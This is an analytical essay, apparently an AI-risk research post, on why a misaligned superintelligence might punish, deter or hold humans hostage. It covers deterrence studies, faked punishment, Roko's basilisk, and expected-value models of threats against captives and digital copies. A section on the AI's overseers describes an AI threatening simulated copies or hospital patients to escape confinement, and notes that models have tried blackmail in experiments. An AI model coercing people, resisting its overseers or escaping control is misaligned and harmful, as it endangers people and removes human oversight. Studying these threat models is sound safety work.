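Most research on crime finds that the certainty and severity of punishment differ in how well they deter people. Nagin argued in a 2013 review, and again in *Deterrence*, that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, street robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on whether police are visible, rose less. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling police patrols in the places with the most crime reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

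Longer sentences have deterred much less crime. Florida courts treat offenders far more harshly once they turn 18, but a careful study of individual records found no clear drop in offending at that age. In California, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with only one such conviction, but this reduction was probably worth far less than the extra imprisonment cost. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters few people, and possibly none.

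The review *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) also found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing*, from the Sentencing Council for England and Wales, found no robust evidence that harsher sentences deter more crime. NSI's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) ranks the speed of punishment behind certainty and ahead of severity as a deterrent.

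However, Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found in laboratory experiments that raising the penalty deterred people more than an equivalent rise in the probability of punishment. Becker's full model allows for either result, depending on people's attitudes to risk. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 and a 50% chance of losing 200 have the same average loss, but people who dislike risk will fear the first more, and people who enjoy risk will fear it less. Criminals may be more willing to gamble than people who volunteer for experiments. *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, an analysis of 24 evaluations of schemes that promise offenders swift and certain penalties, found only a small effect on reoffending.

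These studies compare long sentences with longer ones, so they can't show how people would respond to a threat of something much worse than prison. But they do suggest that an AI should put its effort into preventing sabotage rather than into harsher punishment. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose presence persuades people not to attempt a crime, so there is nobody to punish. An AI with cameras everywhere could also physically stop a saboteur, for example by locking a door before they reached it.

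### What a useful punishment needs

A punishment can deter only if someone is still able to resist, learns of the punishment, and would act differently because of it. The benefit to the AI is roughly

benefit = *N* × *k* × *d* × *h*

where *N* is the number of people who could still do damage, *k* the share of them who hear about the punishment, *d* the amount by which it reduces each person's chance of trying, and *h* the harm that each attempt would do.

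During a takeover, all four of these factors might be large. Suppose a million people have access to equipment the AI needs, half of them hear of a punishment, the punishment lowers each hearer's chance of sabotage by one percentage point, and each act of sabotage would set the AI back by 100 units. One well-publicised punishment would then save the AI 500,000 units. Because the factors multiply, the benefit falls quickly as the AI becomes more secure. If each factor fell to a tenth, the benefit would fall to a ten-thousandth, or 50 units.

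People in a sealed shelter can't reach a power station, so *N* would fall close to zero once the AI had confined everyone. The AI would also have spare power stations by then, so *h* would be small. The share of people who learned of a punishment could fall too, because captives in separate shelters hear only what their captor tells them, and people in storage hear nothing. The AI could show every punishment to everyone awake, but it would then control all their information, so a real punishment would have little advantage over an invented one.

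The effect on behaviour would probably shrink as well. Most captives wouldn't attempt an escape they knew was impossible, whatever the penalty. Those who tried anyway might be desperate or confused, and a worse penalty wouldn't deter them. Deterrence also requires the AI to treat obedient people noticeably better than rebels. An AI that made everyone miserable would have nothing left to threaten them with, so deterrence gives it a reason to treat most of its captives reasonably well.

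Punishing people would also use a smaller share of the AI's resources, perhaps almost none if it had a galaxy's worth. Even then, a tiny benefit would not be a sufficient reason to punish people unless doing so achieved more for the resources used than pretending to.

### Pretended punishment

In *The Rationale of Punishment*, Jeremy Bentham, a founder of deterrence theory, distinguished real punishment, which is what an offender goes through, from apparent punishment, which is what other people think the offender goes through. Only the apparent punishment deters anyone, and the real punishment is purely a harm. If hanging a dummy frightened people as much as hanging a man, Bentham wrote, "it would be folly or cruelty ever to hang a man in person". A punishment that nobody heard about would do its full harm with almost none of the benefit.

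Human governments have trouble faking punishments because too many people would have to keep the secret. A superintelligence could produce a convincing film of a punishment that never happened, along with forged letters from the supposed victim. Simply announcing a punishment might be enough, just as drivers slow down for a speed-camera box without knowing whether there is a camera inside.

Real punishment would have an advantage over faked punishment only if people could tell the two apart. If they couldn't, they would suspect both equally of being fake, and the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the real one. People might trust what they had seen in person, or insist on visiting a prisoner they knew well. This is another reason to expect punishments early, when people could still compare notes and the AI's control of information was incomplete.

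### Roko's basilisk

A much-discussed argument holds that an AI might punish people for failing to help create it. A user called Roko posted the argument in 2010 on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had founded. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* gives the background. Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence that would carry out what humanity would want on reflection.

1. Such an AI would do so much good that it would want to have existed sooner.
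2. Some people know this, and could speed things up by giving money to reduce risks to humanity's survival.
3. They would give more if they expected the AI to punish them for not giving all they could spare.
4. The AI therefore has an incentive to be the kind of agent that punishes them.

There are strong reasons to think that hearing the basilisk argument doesn't put people in danger. The argument is named after a legendary reptile that killed people with a glance. The name reflects the idea that the threat could influence only people who had thought about it, so hearing the argument would endanger them.

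According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Roko was arguing that nobody should build an AI of this kind, not trying to frighten people into donating. Other users promptly rejected his reasoning. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which made the argument famous and gave outsiders the impression that people on the site believed it.

The simplest objection is that the punishment would come too late. By the time the AI exists, people have already given their money or kept it, and hurting them can't change what they did. A court can't undo a crime either, but punishing one offender can deter others. Roko's AI would have no one left to deter, because it only needs to be created once.

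### The acausal version

Roko tries to get around this with acausal reasoning. An agent reasoning this way makes its choice partly because distant agents who reason alike, or who predict that choice, will act accordingly, even though no signal passes between them. LessWrong's article illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing.

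Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. It therefore defects, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy who is bound to make the same choice, the only possible results are $10 each for cooperating or $1 each for defecting, so cooperating is better. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, which would let such players cooperate.

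The threat in Roko's argument relies on a similar connection across time. Alice lives before Bob, but she has read the program that will determine everything he does. According to the program, Bob will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Alice is sure that Bob will one day exist, his program gives her a reason to leave the money. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he couldn't threaten her, because she would see from his program that he wouldn't punish anyone for a decision already made.

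This requires Alice to know a great deal about Bob. To see how much, suppose a person predicts correctly with probability *r* whether a future AI will punish, whichever it is going to do. They help the AI with probability *x* if they expect punishment and *y* if they don't. Being an AI that punishes then raises the chance that they help by

(2*r* − 1)(*x* − *y*)

Suppose a person's help is worth 100 units to the AI, punishing someone who refuses uses up 1 unit, and fear of punishment raises the chance of helping from 5% to 10%. If people correctly predict whether the AI will punish refusal 99% of the time, a policy of punishing gains the AI 4.9 units per person and uses up about 0.9. If they're right 51% of the time, the policy gains 0.1 units and still uses up about 0.9. If they're guessing, it gains nothing.

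Real people can do little better than guess what a future AI would do. Someone who fears one after reading an alarming post would be just as afraid if the AI were never going to punish anyone, so the fear gives the AI no reason to do so. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to put themselves in Alice's position even if they tried. He added that an AI would much rather have people believe in the punishment than spend resources carrying it out. To be open to the threat, a person would have to predict the AI well enough to know that it wasn't bluffing.

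People can also remove the incentive by refusing to respond. If *x* equals *y*, the AI gains nothing however accurately they predict it, and carrying out the punishments still uses resources. In 2010, Yudkowsky recommended such a policy of accepting distant bargains that benefit both sides and ignoring distant blackmail. Whether capable agents would generally adopt it is a separate question. Threats might also backfire, making *x* smaller than *y*. One commenter told Roko that the prospect of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks outside the researchers' offices rather than more donations, and Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

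*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a dissenting post, finds the usual reasons for dismissing this kind of extortion inconclusive. It also points out that knowing about an argument can predictably change what people do. Roko also reported that one person had terrible nightmares about the idea. But an argument can frighten people without giving any future AI a reason to carry out the threat.

The argument is even weaker for misaligned AIs. People have no more reason to obey one imagined AI than another, and a rival AI could threaten anyone who helped the first. A person can't tell which of them will exist and can't satisfy them all, and each threat gives some reason to oppose the AI behind it.

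### Reputation among future rivals

An AI that had defeated humanity might still punish people if it expected to meet other AIs or alien civilisations and wanted them to know that it punishes opponents. This seems to be the strongest reason for punishment after a takeover, because they would still be free and might be powerful.

The economist Reinhard Selten analysed a business version of the problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival opens a shop, each earns 2 if the chain tolerates it and 0 if the chain starts a price war. A price war therefore costs the chain 2, but the chain gains 3 for every later rival it scares away.

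In the twentieth and last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare, so it will tolerate the one there. The rival in the nineteenth town knows this, and so knows that a price war there would be pointless too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed how a reputation could deter rivals despite this reasoning. If rivals think there is a small chance that the chain likes price wars, even an ordinary chain will fight early on to keep them unsure. With Selten's numbers, a rival stays out if it thinks a price war is at least as likely as not. With *n* towns left, an initial probability of (1/2)ⁿ that the chain likes price wars is enough to keep a rival out. A probability of one in a thousand therefore keeps rivals out as long as at least ten towns remain.

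An AI with a long series of future rivals might therefore value a reputation for punishing, even if it took no pleasure in punishment. But the chain in the model rarely has to fight while its reputation holds, so the AI might seldom have to punish anyone. Hurting captives also probably would not build the right kind of reputation.

A chain store loses money in a price war, which is why starting one is evidence that it will fight other competitors. Punishing a few captives would use so little of an AI's resources that it would reveal almost nothing about whether the AI would risk a war with an equal. Not every rival would care about pain, either. An AI that valued only paperclips would care whether it might lose them, so destroying a defeated enemy's factories would be a more relevant warning than tormenting the enemy's engineers.

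The rival would also have to believe the AI's record of punishment. An AI that could forge a convincing record wouldn't need a real one, and the record would add nothing if the rival could predict the AI's behaviour by examining its program. Real punishment is therefore most useful when a rival can check what happened in the past but can't read the AI's intentions directly. Nobody knows how common that situation would be among advanced civilisations.

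A reputation for cruelty can also discourage surrender. Near the end of the Second World War, many German soldiers tried to surrender to American or British forces because they feared Soviet captivity. An AI known to torment defeated opponents would give later opponents a reason to fight to the end, while a reputation for treating prisoners decently might persuade some to give up early.

Reputation would matter more if several AIs were still competing on Earth and needed human help. One of them might punish engineers who had worked for a rival to deter others from doing the same. The audience would be large, well informed and able to choose sides. Even then, the AI could often do as well by offering engineers better terms, and it would have to avoid driving frightened people to its competitors.

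### Wanting people to suffer for what they did

Retribution is punishment that an agent wants for its own sake, because it thinks the offender deserves it. *A typology of s-risks* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) lists retribution with sadism and hatred as a motive for intentional harm, and gives excessively cruel criminal punishment as an example. For an AI that wanted retribution, making people suffer would be a final goal rather than an instrumental one.

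Deterrence and retribution can look alike from outside, since both lead to punishment after an offence. But an AI interested only in deterrence would have no use for secret punishment and would willingly substitute a convincing fake. A retributive AI would reject the fake, and would go on punishing even after every possible rebel was dead or powerless. Its motive would remain even as growing power made punishment less useful.

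A desire for retribution could still have instrumental origins. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger benefits people partly because it makes them retaliate even when doing so leaves them worse off, and others who know this leave them alone. Evolution could therefore favour a real wish for revenge over a policy of retaliating only when it is worthwhile. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide suggests that similar selection pressures might produce vengeful motives in AIs. An AI trained by competing repeatedly against others might learn to retaliate because it deterred them, and then keep retaliating when there was nobody left to deter. It might also learn vengeful behaviour from human writing.

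The number of people such an AI would punish depends on whom it blamed. Most people would have done nothing to resist it, and if it shared the common human view that a penalty should fit the offence, the punishment would eventually end. But people have often blamed whole nations for what a few members did, and an AI that had learned to think about guilt this way might also punish those who had never opposed it.

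## Hostages held against those who care about them

A saboteur who would accept any punishment for himself might still surrender to protect his children. An AI that held the children could use them to influence him, regardless of what they had done. Suffering has a more direct role here than in forced labour or experiments. Pain adds little to most work and often spoils scientific results, but the prospect of his children's pain is what would make the father give in.

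The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), contrasts hurting people with ordinary force. Force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but hurting works only on someone who can feel pain or has something to lose. Unless the attacker enjoys it or wants revenge, the only purpose of hurting people is to change somebody's behaviour. For that to work, the person being coerced has to expect the harm and be able to avoid it by giving in.

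### Threats and warnings

A person makes a threat by saying he will do harm unless someone meets a demand, when he would otherwise have no reason to do it. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), separates threats from statements about what someone would do anyway. A shopkeeper who says he will match a competitor's price cuts is giving a warning, because matching them is in his interest. But if a driver says he will ram any car that doesn't give way, he is making a threat, because ramming it would damage his own car and gain him nothing.

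The same distinction between warnings and threats applies to captives. Suppose an AI tells someone who cares about its captives that it will stop heating their shelter unless that person pays. If the AI has no other reason to heat the shelter, this is a warning, and it is easy to believe because turning off the heating saves energy. If the AI instead threatens to make an extra effort to hurt the captives, the person may wonder why it would bother once the demand had failed.

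Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes trade from extortion in a similar way. Trade leaves both sides better off than they would have been by default, while extortion relies on making the target worse off than that. Baumann admits that the default can be hard to identify. An AI that neglected its captives could offer to treat them better in exchange for concessions, without threatening anyone. The worse it treated them by default, the more it could ask for, so it might have a reason to let conditions get worse before making the offer.

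### The target's choice

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, treats a threat as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can then punish or accept the result. One of its examples was a recent robbery in New York. An elderly woman handed a bank clerk a note saying that her glass contained acid and that she would throw it at him unless he filled a bag with money, and he gave her $3,420.

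Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, puts illustrative numbers on the clerk's choice. Refusing without being punished would do him no damage, complying would do 20 units, and refusing and being punished would do 100. If *p* is the chance of punishment, refusing does him 100*p* units of damage on average. He should therefore comply if *p* is more than a fifth. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In general, a target should give in if

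*p* > *D* / *H*

where *D* is what meeting the demand would cost the target and *H* is how bad the target would find the threatened harm. The clerk couldn't tell acid from water by looking at it, but he didn't have to be sure. A 20% chance that the woman had acid and would throw it was enough.

With hostages, *H* depends on how much the target cares about them. A target that cares only a little will give in only to small demands. If the demand is so large that *D* is greater than *H*, the target should refuse even if it is certain that the threat is real.

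Giving in can also encourage further threats. If the clerk expected that complying would lead to three more robberies on the same terms, his expected loss from complying would be 80 units and the critical risk would rise to 80%. Baumann suggests that this may be why many people feel so strongly that people shouldn't give in to extortion.

### When a threat is worth making

Suppose an AI gains *d* if the target gives in, and loses *c* if the target refuses and the AI carries out the threat. Let *q* be the chance that the target gives in. If the AI has bound itself to carry out the threat, and making it costs nothing, its average gain is

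*qd* − (1 − *q*)*c*

This is positive when

*q* > *c* / (*c* + *d*)

If *d* is 100 and *c* is 1, the threat is worth making whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. With a 2% chance of success, the AI would gain an average of 2 units and lose an average of 0.98, for a net gain of 1.02. But the target would refuse 98% of the time, and the AI would then carry out the threat. Hostages are therefore in the most danger when the AI loses little by hurting them, because it could then gain on average from threats it expected to fail.

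| Cost of carrying out the threat, if success is worth 100 | Chance of success needed to break even | How often the AI would then carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 83% | 17% |

A threat could have a low chance of success because few targets would give in and the AI couldn't tell which ones. If it could identify the one target in fifty that would give in, it would threaten only that one. It would gain just as much, save the 0.98 it would otherwise spend carrying out failed threats, and never have to hurt anyone. In this model, an AI that understands its targets better does less harm to its hostages.

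Baumann works through a similar example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. By the formulas above, her threat is worth making if there is more than a one in three chance that Bob will give in. Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that she will press the button. If pressing it destroyed $5,000 of Alice's money, she would need the chance of Bob giving in to be more than five in six.

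Baumann also thinks extortion works well only if carrying out the threat would hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling disagrees, arguing in *The Art of Commitment* that the harm to the threatener needn't matter much if the other side believes the threat. He points out that a driver could successfully threaten to smash their new car into an old one. Schelling seems to be right about threats that people believe, but a threat is harder to believe if carrying it out would badly hurt the threatener.

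*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* leaves open how large a threat an extortionist would choose. Suppose an AI that threatens digital copies could raise its chance of success from 2% to 3% by threatening ten times as many. Suppose also that success is worth 100 units of resources to the AI, and that it carries out the threat whenever the threat fails. If carrying out the original threat takes 1 unit and the larger one takes 10, threatening more copies turns an expected gain of 1.02 units into an expected loss of 6.7. If they take only 0.01 and 0.1 units, the expected gain rises from 1.99 to 2.90. Being able to run copies with very few resources could therefore give an AI a reason to make very large threats, even if the extra copies hardly improved its chances.

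### When a threat fails

Once the target has refused, the AI can no longer gain *d* and would only lose *c* by carrying out the threat. A target who realises this will expect the AI to back down, and so will refuse. To make the threat credible, the AI needs a commitment, which means binding its future conduct in a way that others can see and believe. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the standard example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws away the steering wheel.

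Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will lose if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Schelling adds that it can hand the decision to an agent who is paid for carrying out the threat and doesn't bear the loss.

AIs might have better ways than people do to make threats credible. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) that an AI could delegate its decisions to a successor with particular goals, and that other AIs could check its commitments with tools for reading an AI's internals. An AI holding hostages might put them under the control of a simple program that would hurt them automatically if no payment arrived.

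According to Schelling, the more certain a threatener is to carry out its threat, the less likely it is to have to, because the target will probably give in. But if the threat fails anyway, both sides want a way out, and a perfect commitment leaves none. The target might also have committed to refusing before it learned of the threat. The hostages would then suffer even though neither side wanted them to.

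An AI that can't prove its commitment can still build a reputation for carrying out its threats. Schelling notes that someone can divide a large threat into a series of smaller ones and carry out the first few to show that the rest are serious. An AI with many hostages could easily do this, so some of them might suffer even if the target eventually gave in.

### Humans still resisting

During a takeover, the obvious people for an AI to threaten would be those who could still stop it, such as the crew of a missile submarine or engineers with access to its power supply. This requires only one powerful AI. The captives might be whole cities, as they were for nuclear strategists in the 1960s. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, proposed that in a nuclear war America should attack Soviet forces and spare Soviet cities. Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently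 frantic* (2026) quotes Schelling explaining that live cities were valuable as hostages. Destroying them at once would have left the enemy no reason to hold back.

An AI that had occupied a city would hardly need to prove that it held captives or that they could suffer. Proving that it held a particular person would be harder. Kidnappers can prove this by relaying the answer to a question that only the hostage could answer, but a superintelligence might work out the answer from the person's messages or get it from a digital copy of them. It could also forge their voice and face, so people would have good reason to distrust anything short of a visit or the release of a hostage.

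People also couldn't read the AI's program to check whether it had committed itself to carrying out a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that this might help them. If the AI can predict people accurately but they can't predict it, they can commit to refusing and it will know they mean it, whereas it can't prove its own commitments to them. Being unable to prove them might also lead the AI to hurt some captives to show that its threats are real.

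Resisters could try to make themselves unreachable. Schelling points out that kidnappers can't expect a ransom if they can't contact the family, and suggests a law to confine a victim's friends and relatives immediately, though he admits it may be impractical. Italy did something similar in 1991, when it began freezing the assets of victims' families so that they couldn't pay. Kidnapping for ransom became much rarer over the following decade, although better policing probably helped. A submarine crew that stopped listening to its radio would also be hard to threaten.

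Announcing a refusal to pay is less reliable. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017) found that Western hostages did much worse if their governments refused to make concessions, and found no clear evidence that refusing had made a country's citizens less likely to be kidnapped. Kidnappers may not believe that a government will stick to its policy, or may have other reasons to take hostages. A superintelligence should be better than kidnappers at telling whether people would really refuse.

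Complete surrender is the largest demand and might be the least likely to work. The Stimson Center quotes Schelling's observation that pain has to appear to depend on what the victim does. People who surrendered to a misaligned superintelligence would no longer have any way to make it keep its promises, so they might reasonably expect their families to be no safer afterwards. The superintelligence might do better to demand something smaller, such as a password or a few days' delay in launching an attack.

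An AI could also threaten to bomb a city or cut off its water. Such threats would usually be frightening enough, and the AI would not need to keep anyone alive to suffer. A kidnapper with only one hostage has a reason to threaten pain rather than death, because killing the hostage would leave him with nothing to bargain with. That reason would hardly apply to an AI with millions of hostages. Once resistance ended, the AI would have no reason to threaten people on Earth.

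### A rival AI that values humans

The threat could last much longer if another AI cared about the captives. Suppose two superintelligences share the solar system after a takeover, and neither can defeat the other without unacceptable losses. One values humans. The other holds captive humans or digital copies of them, and wants more of its rival's matter and energy. It might threaten to harm its captives for as long as the two kept bargaining.

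Agential s-risks are those caused deliberately. Baumann writes that they could arise in an escalating conflict if one side threatens to bring about the worst possible outcomes unless the other yields. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide adds that AIs might cause harm this way even if none of them wanted it for its own sake. All of them would prefer a deal, but human wars show that even rational opponents don't always reach one.

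The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes a 2024 agenda whose primary concern was AIs deliberately creating suffering during conflicts with one another. There is no direct evidence that this is likely. But a threat can become more effective as the harm increases, whereas an AI that uses people for labour or experiments usually gains nothing from extra pain. If the target cared about every copy equally, doubling the number of copies would double *H* in its formula, so the captor might be able to make larger demands by running more copies.

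How much a superintelligence could gain by threatening its captives would depend on how much its rival cared about them. A rival that would give up only a billionth of its resources to protect them couldn't be made to give up more, though that might still amount to a galaxy. A rival that cared about humans more than anything else might give up nearly everything except what it needed to protect the humans in its own territory.

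### What a rival could check

Another superintelligence could examine evidence much more carefully than people could. It might demand to inspect the captor's computers, or ask for a cryptographic proof that a certain program had run. Such proofs already exist for simpler programs, and they can be checked without running the program again. But a proof that a program ran doesn't show that the program is a faithful copy of a real person. To verify that, the other superintelligence would need its own records of the person or access to the original brain.

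No inspection could settle whether the copy felt anything, since that depends on which theory of consciousness is right. But a rival that thought there was a 50% chance that copies could suffer would count a threat against them as half as bad as if it were certain. With Casselman's numbers, its critical risk would rise from 20% to 40%. A captor facing such a rival would do better to threaten living people. If the rival was confident that copies could suffer, the captor could use them instead, since they are much easier to multiply.

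The threat depends on what the rival believes about suffering, even if those beliefs are false. If the rival believed that a crude model of a person could suffer, the captor could use crude models, and perhaps nobody would suffer. If the rival could recognise an imitation, the captor would need a real person or a detailed copy. Better inspection would prevent bluffing, but it would also give the captor a reason to hold captives who could suffer.

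The captor might not need humans, either. Sotala and Gloor mention that civilisations might create suffering to extort agents that care about reducing it. If the rival cared about all suffering equally, the captor could threaten whatever minds took the fewest resources to run, which probably wouldn't be human. It would need preserved humans only if the rival cared especially about humans, or about those particular people.

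### Hostages compared with war

The captor could instead threaten to destroy its rival's factories. This would work against almost any AI, because factories are useful for almost any goal. But the captor would have to get past the rival's defences, and it would probably lose factories of its own. Hurting captives, who are already in its territory, would take very few resources.

The rival might have no threat that is as easy to carry out in return. If the captor cared only about paperclips, the rival couldn't upset it by making paperclips and then melting them, because the total would be unchanged. It would have to attack existing paperclips or the materials for making more. An AI that cares about suffering is easier to threaten, because someone else can always create more suffering.

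Retaliation could still make hostage-taking unprofitable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button too, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it when she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500. She then needs a 71% chance of success to make the threat worthwhile, up from 33%. But if deterrence fails, both press their buttons and lose more than they would have otherwise.

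A rival could refuse to trade with any AI that took hostages, and the lost trade might be worth more than any ransom. Other AIs might refuse too, since few would want to be threatened themselves. Several captors might instead threaten the same rival and try to outdo one another. Baumann tentatively thinks this would work badly for the captors, because an agent that couldn't meet every demand would have a stronger reason to refuse them all.

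This scenario requires people to have built at least one powerful AI that values humans and another that doesn't, with neither able to defeat the other outright. The misaligned AI would have to get hold of people or detailed records of their brains, and know that its rival cared about them. An AI that expected threats might hide its concern for humans, though that would be hard while protecting billions of them. The scenario seems considerably less likely than a takeover by a single AI, but the suffering could be much greater and last much longer.

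### The AI's own overseers

An AI confined to one computer might threaten the people guarding it. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed a thought experiment about this in 2010. In Slate Star Codex's summary, the AI says it is running a million conscious copies of the person it is talking to, and will torture them unless the person lets it out. The person replies that they don't care about copies of themselves. The AI answers that it started the simulation five minutes ago, so a million people who think they are the original are now having this conversation, each with about a one in a million chance of being right.

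This version therefore appeals to the person's fear for themselves and doesn't require them to care about anybody else. The philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a similar case in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). Dr. Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

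However, the overseer has much less reason to believe the threat than Dr. Evil does. An AI that knew someone only from typed conversations could hardly have a detailed copy of their brain. Running a million copies at 10¹⁸ calculations per second each would also take 10²⁴ calculations per second, or about a billion of the leading AI chips of 2023. A superintelligence might find a more efficient method, but an overseer could still check how much hardware the AI had.

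An AI that could simulate its overseer accurately would also know how they would react to a threat against the copies. Many people would switch the machine off, which would end the simulation, and the threat would have shown them that the AI was dangerous. An AI that could predict this would have no reason to make the threat, and one that couldn't probably wouldn't have accurate copies of the overseer. The threat therefore makes sense only against someone the AI has good reason to think will give in.

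The AI's makers can ensure that nobody is able to release it alone, however frightened they are. Schelling gives the examples of bank vaults with time locks and lorries with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm. If several people in different places had to agree to release an AI, it would have to persuade or frighten them all.

A more realistic AI might gain control of a hospital's equipment and threaten the patients. Its overseers would be sure that the patients existed and could suffer, but a threat to kill the patients would be enough to frighten the overseers. Blackmail without hostages might be even easier, and current models have tried it in experiments. None of these threats requires a second powerful AI or people preserved after a takeover. They would also stop being useful once the AI had escaped and no longer needed anything from its overseers.

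### Why caring creates a target

Hostages are valuable to a captor only because someone else cares about them. If nobody powerful cared about humans, a misaligned AI could gain nothing by threatening them. Building an AI that values humans could therefore give another AI a reason to hold them hostage.

The risk that humans could be held hostage against an AI that cares about them isn't a good reason to build AIs that don't care. Rich parents are more likely than poor ones to have a child kidnapped for ransom, and the sensible response is to protect the child. A powerful AI that valued humans could prevent other AIs from capturing them. An indifferent one wouldn't protect them, and they could still die or suffer for other reasons.

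Captives can also be treated better because someone cares about them. A captor that hopes to be paid for releasing them has a reason to keep them alive and healthy. Someone who cares about them could also offer regular payments for good treatment, which would be trade rather than extortion. Even a captor with no concern for people might then provide medicine and decent shelter. But these payments could also encourage the AI to take more captives.

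The danger is probably greatest when a power cares enough about humans to pay a large ransom but isn't strong enough to rescue them. A power that cared only slightly would pay little, perhaps less than it would take to keep the captives alive. A distant civilisation that had no means of reaching them could also pay too little.

Someone can also care deeply about hostages but refuse to pay a ransom for them. A parent who has sworn never to pay a ransom may love their child as much as one who would pay anything. The oath may make the child safer if kidnappers believe it. If they don't, or if they take the child before hearing about it, the parent may have to choose between breaking the oath and letting the child suffer. An AI that valued humans could face the same choice, unless it had a better defence, such as a surrogate goal that drew threats away from the humans.

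## Bargaining with civilisations elsewhere

An AI that had defeated everyone on Earth could still expect its probes to meet alien civilisations, or AIs that aliens had built, and these might care about captive humans. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation and that whoever ran the simulation was watching. In either case, it might keep people, or records of them, for later dealings. It could sell them to someone who valued them, offer them as proof of its good conduct, or study them to learn how evolved species behave. It could also threaten to hurt them, which is the only one of these uses that would give it a reason to want anyone to suffer.

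### A very long wait

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimated when such a meeting might happen. They assume that an advanced civilisation arises from lifeless matter only after several very unlikely steps. The chance of completing *n* steps rises with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely, so most civilisations should appear far in the future, on planets that stay habitable for longer than Earth. To explain why humans appeared so early, Hanson and colleagues suppose that some civilisations expand quickly and prevent new ones from evolving in the regions they take, so a civilisation like ours must evolve before they arrive.

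On these assumptions, expanding civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and humanity or its successors could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Astronomers haven't seen any because these civilisations expand so fast that they would arrive soon after their light.

The model assumes that these civilisations visibly change the regions they control. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes this. Astronomers have looked for galaxies that glow with the waste heat of a civilisation using most of the galaxy's starlight, and found no obvious cases. But machines that spread quietly could escape such a search, so an AI couldn't be sure that nobody was nearby.

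An AI that wanted people only for a future meeting with another civilisation would have no use for them during a wait of 200 million years. It would probably store brain scans, which can't suffer, and make digital copies of the people if a civilisation wanted to trade for them.

### Selling people to someone who wants them

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research include trade with aliens among the reasons an AI might keep humans alive. He accepts that nearly every civilisation might have better uses for its resources. But saving humans would take so few resources that a tiny fraction of civilisations could be enough.

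Suppose an AI expects to control a million galaxies, which is within the range that Hanson and colleagues predict for an expanding civilisation. If keeping humans as digital copies takes a trillionth of its resources, it uses a millionth of a galaxy, or about 100,000 stars. Keeping them is worthwhile if the AI thinks it has more than a one in a million chance of meeting a civilisation that would trade a whole galaxy for them. If no civilisation would ever give more than a single star for them, the AI should delete the copies.

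One reader of Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that dealings with aliens would give an AI a reason to keep humans at only 5% to 10%. Aliens who were merely kind might prefer to create a trillion happy beings of their own. They would trade for humans only if the loss of humans in particular saddened them, and no number of other happy beings could make up for it. This is a good objection, and Soares also finds the idea of a sale too specific to be likely.

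Some buyers might want humans because they were rare, just as a museum would pay far more for a real dodo egg than for a perfect plaster one. But such a collector might not care how the humans felt, and might keep them in conditions that suited the collection. A sale therefore makes good treatment more likely only if the buyer cares about the people's welfare as well as their existence.

Even a caring buyer might not protect every copy of a person. The AI could keep an undamaged scan to sell and do whatever it liked with other copies. It could also sell the same scan to several buyers, some kinder than others. To protect every copy, a buyer would need some way to find out whether the AI had mistreated any of them, and would have to refuse to deal with it if it had.

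### Good conduct towards one's makers

An AI might also spare people to make a good impression on other civilisations it might meet. It couldn't know whether they would be stronger than it was, or what they would think of an AI that had killed its makers. Some might be AIs that had remained loyal to their own makers and regarded such an AI as a menace. They might refuse to trade with it, or join forces against it. Sparing people would take few resources and, unlike killing them, could be reversed later, so it might seem a sensible precaution.

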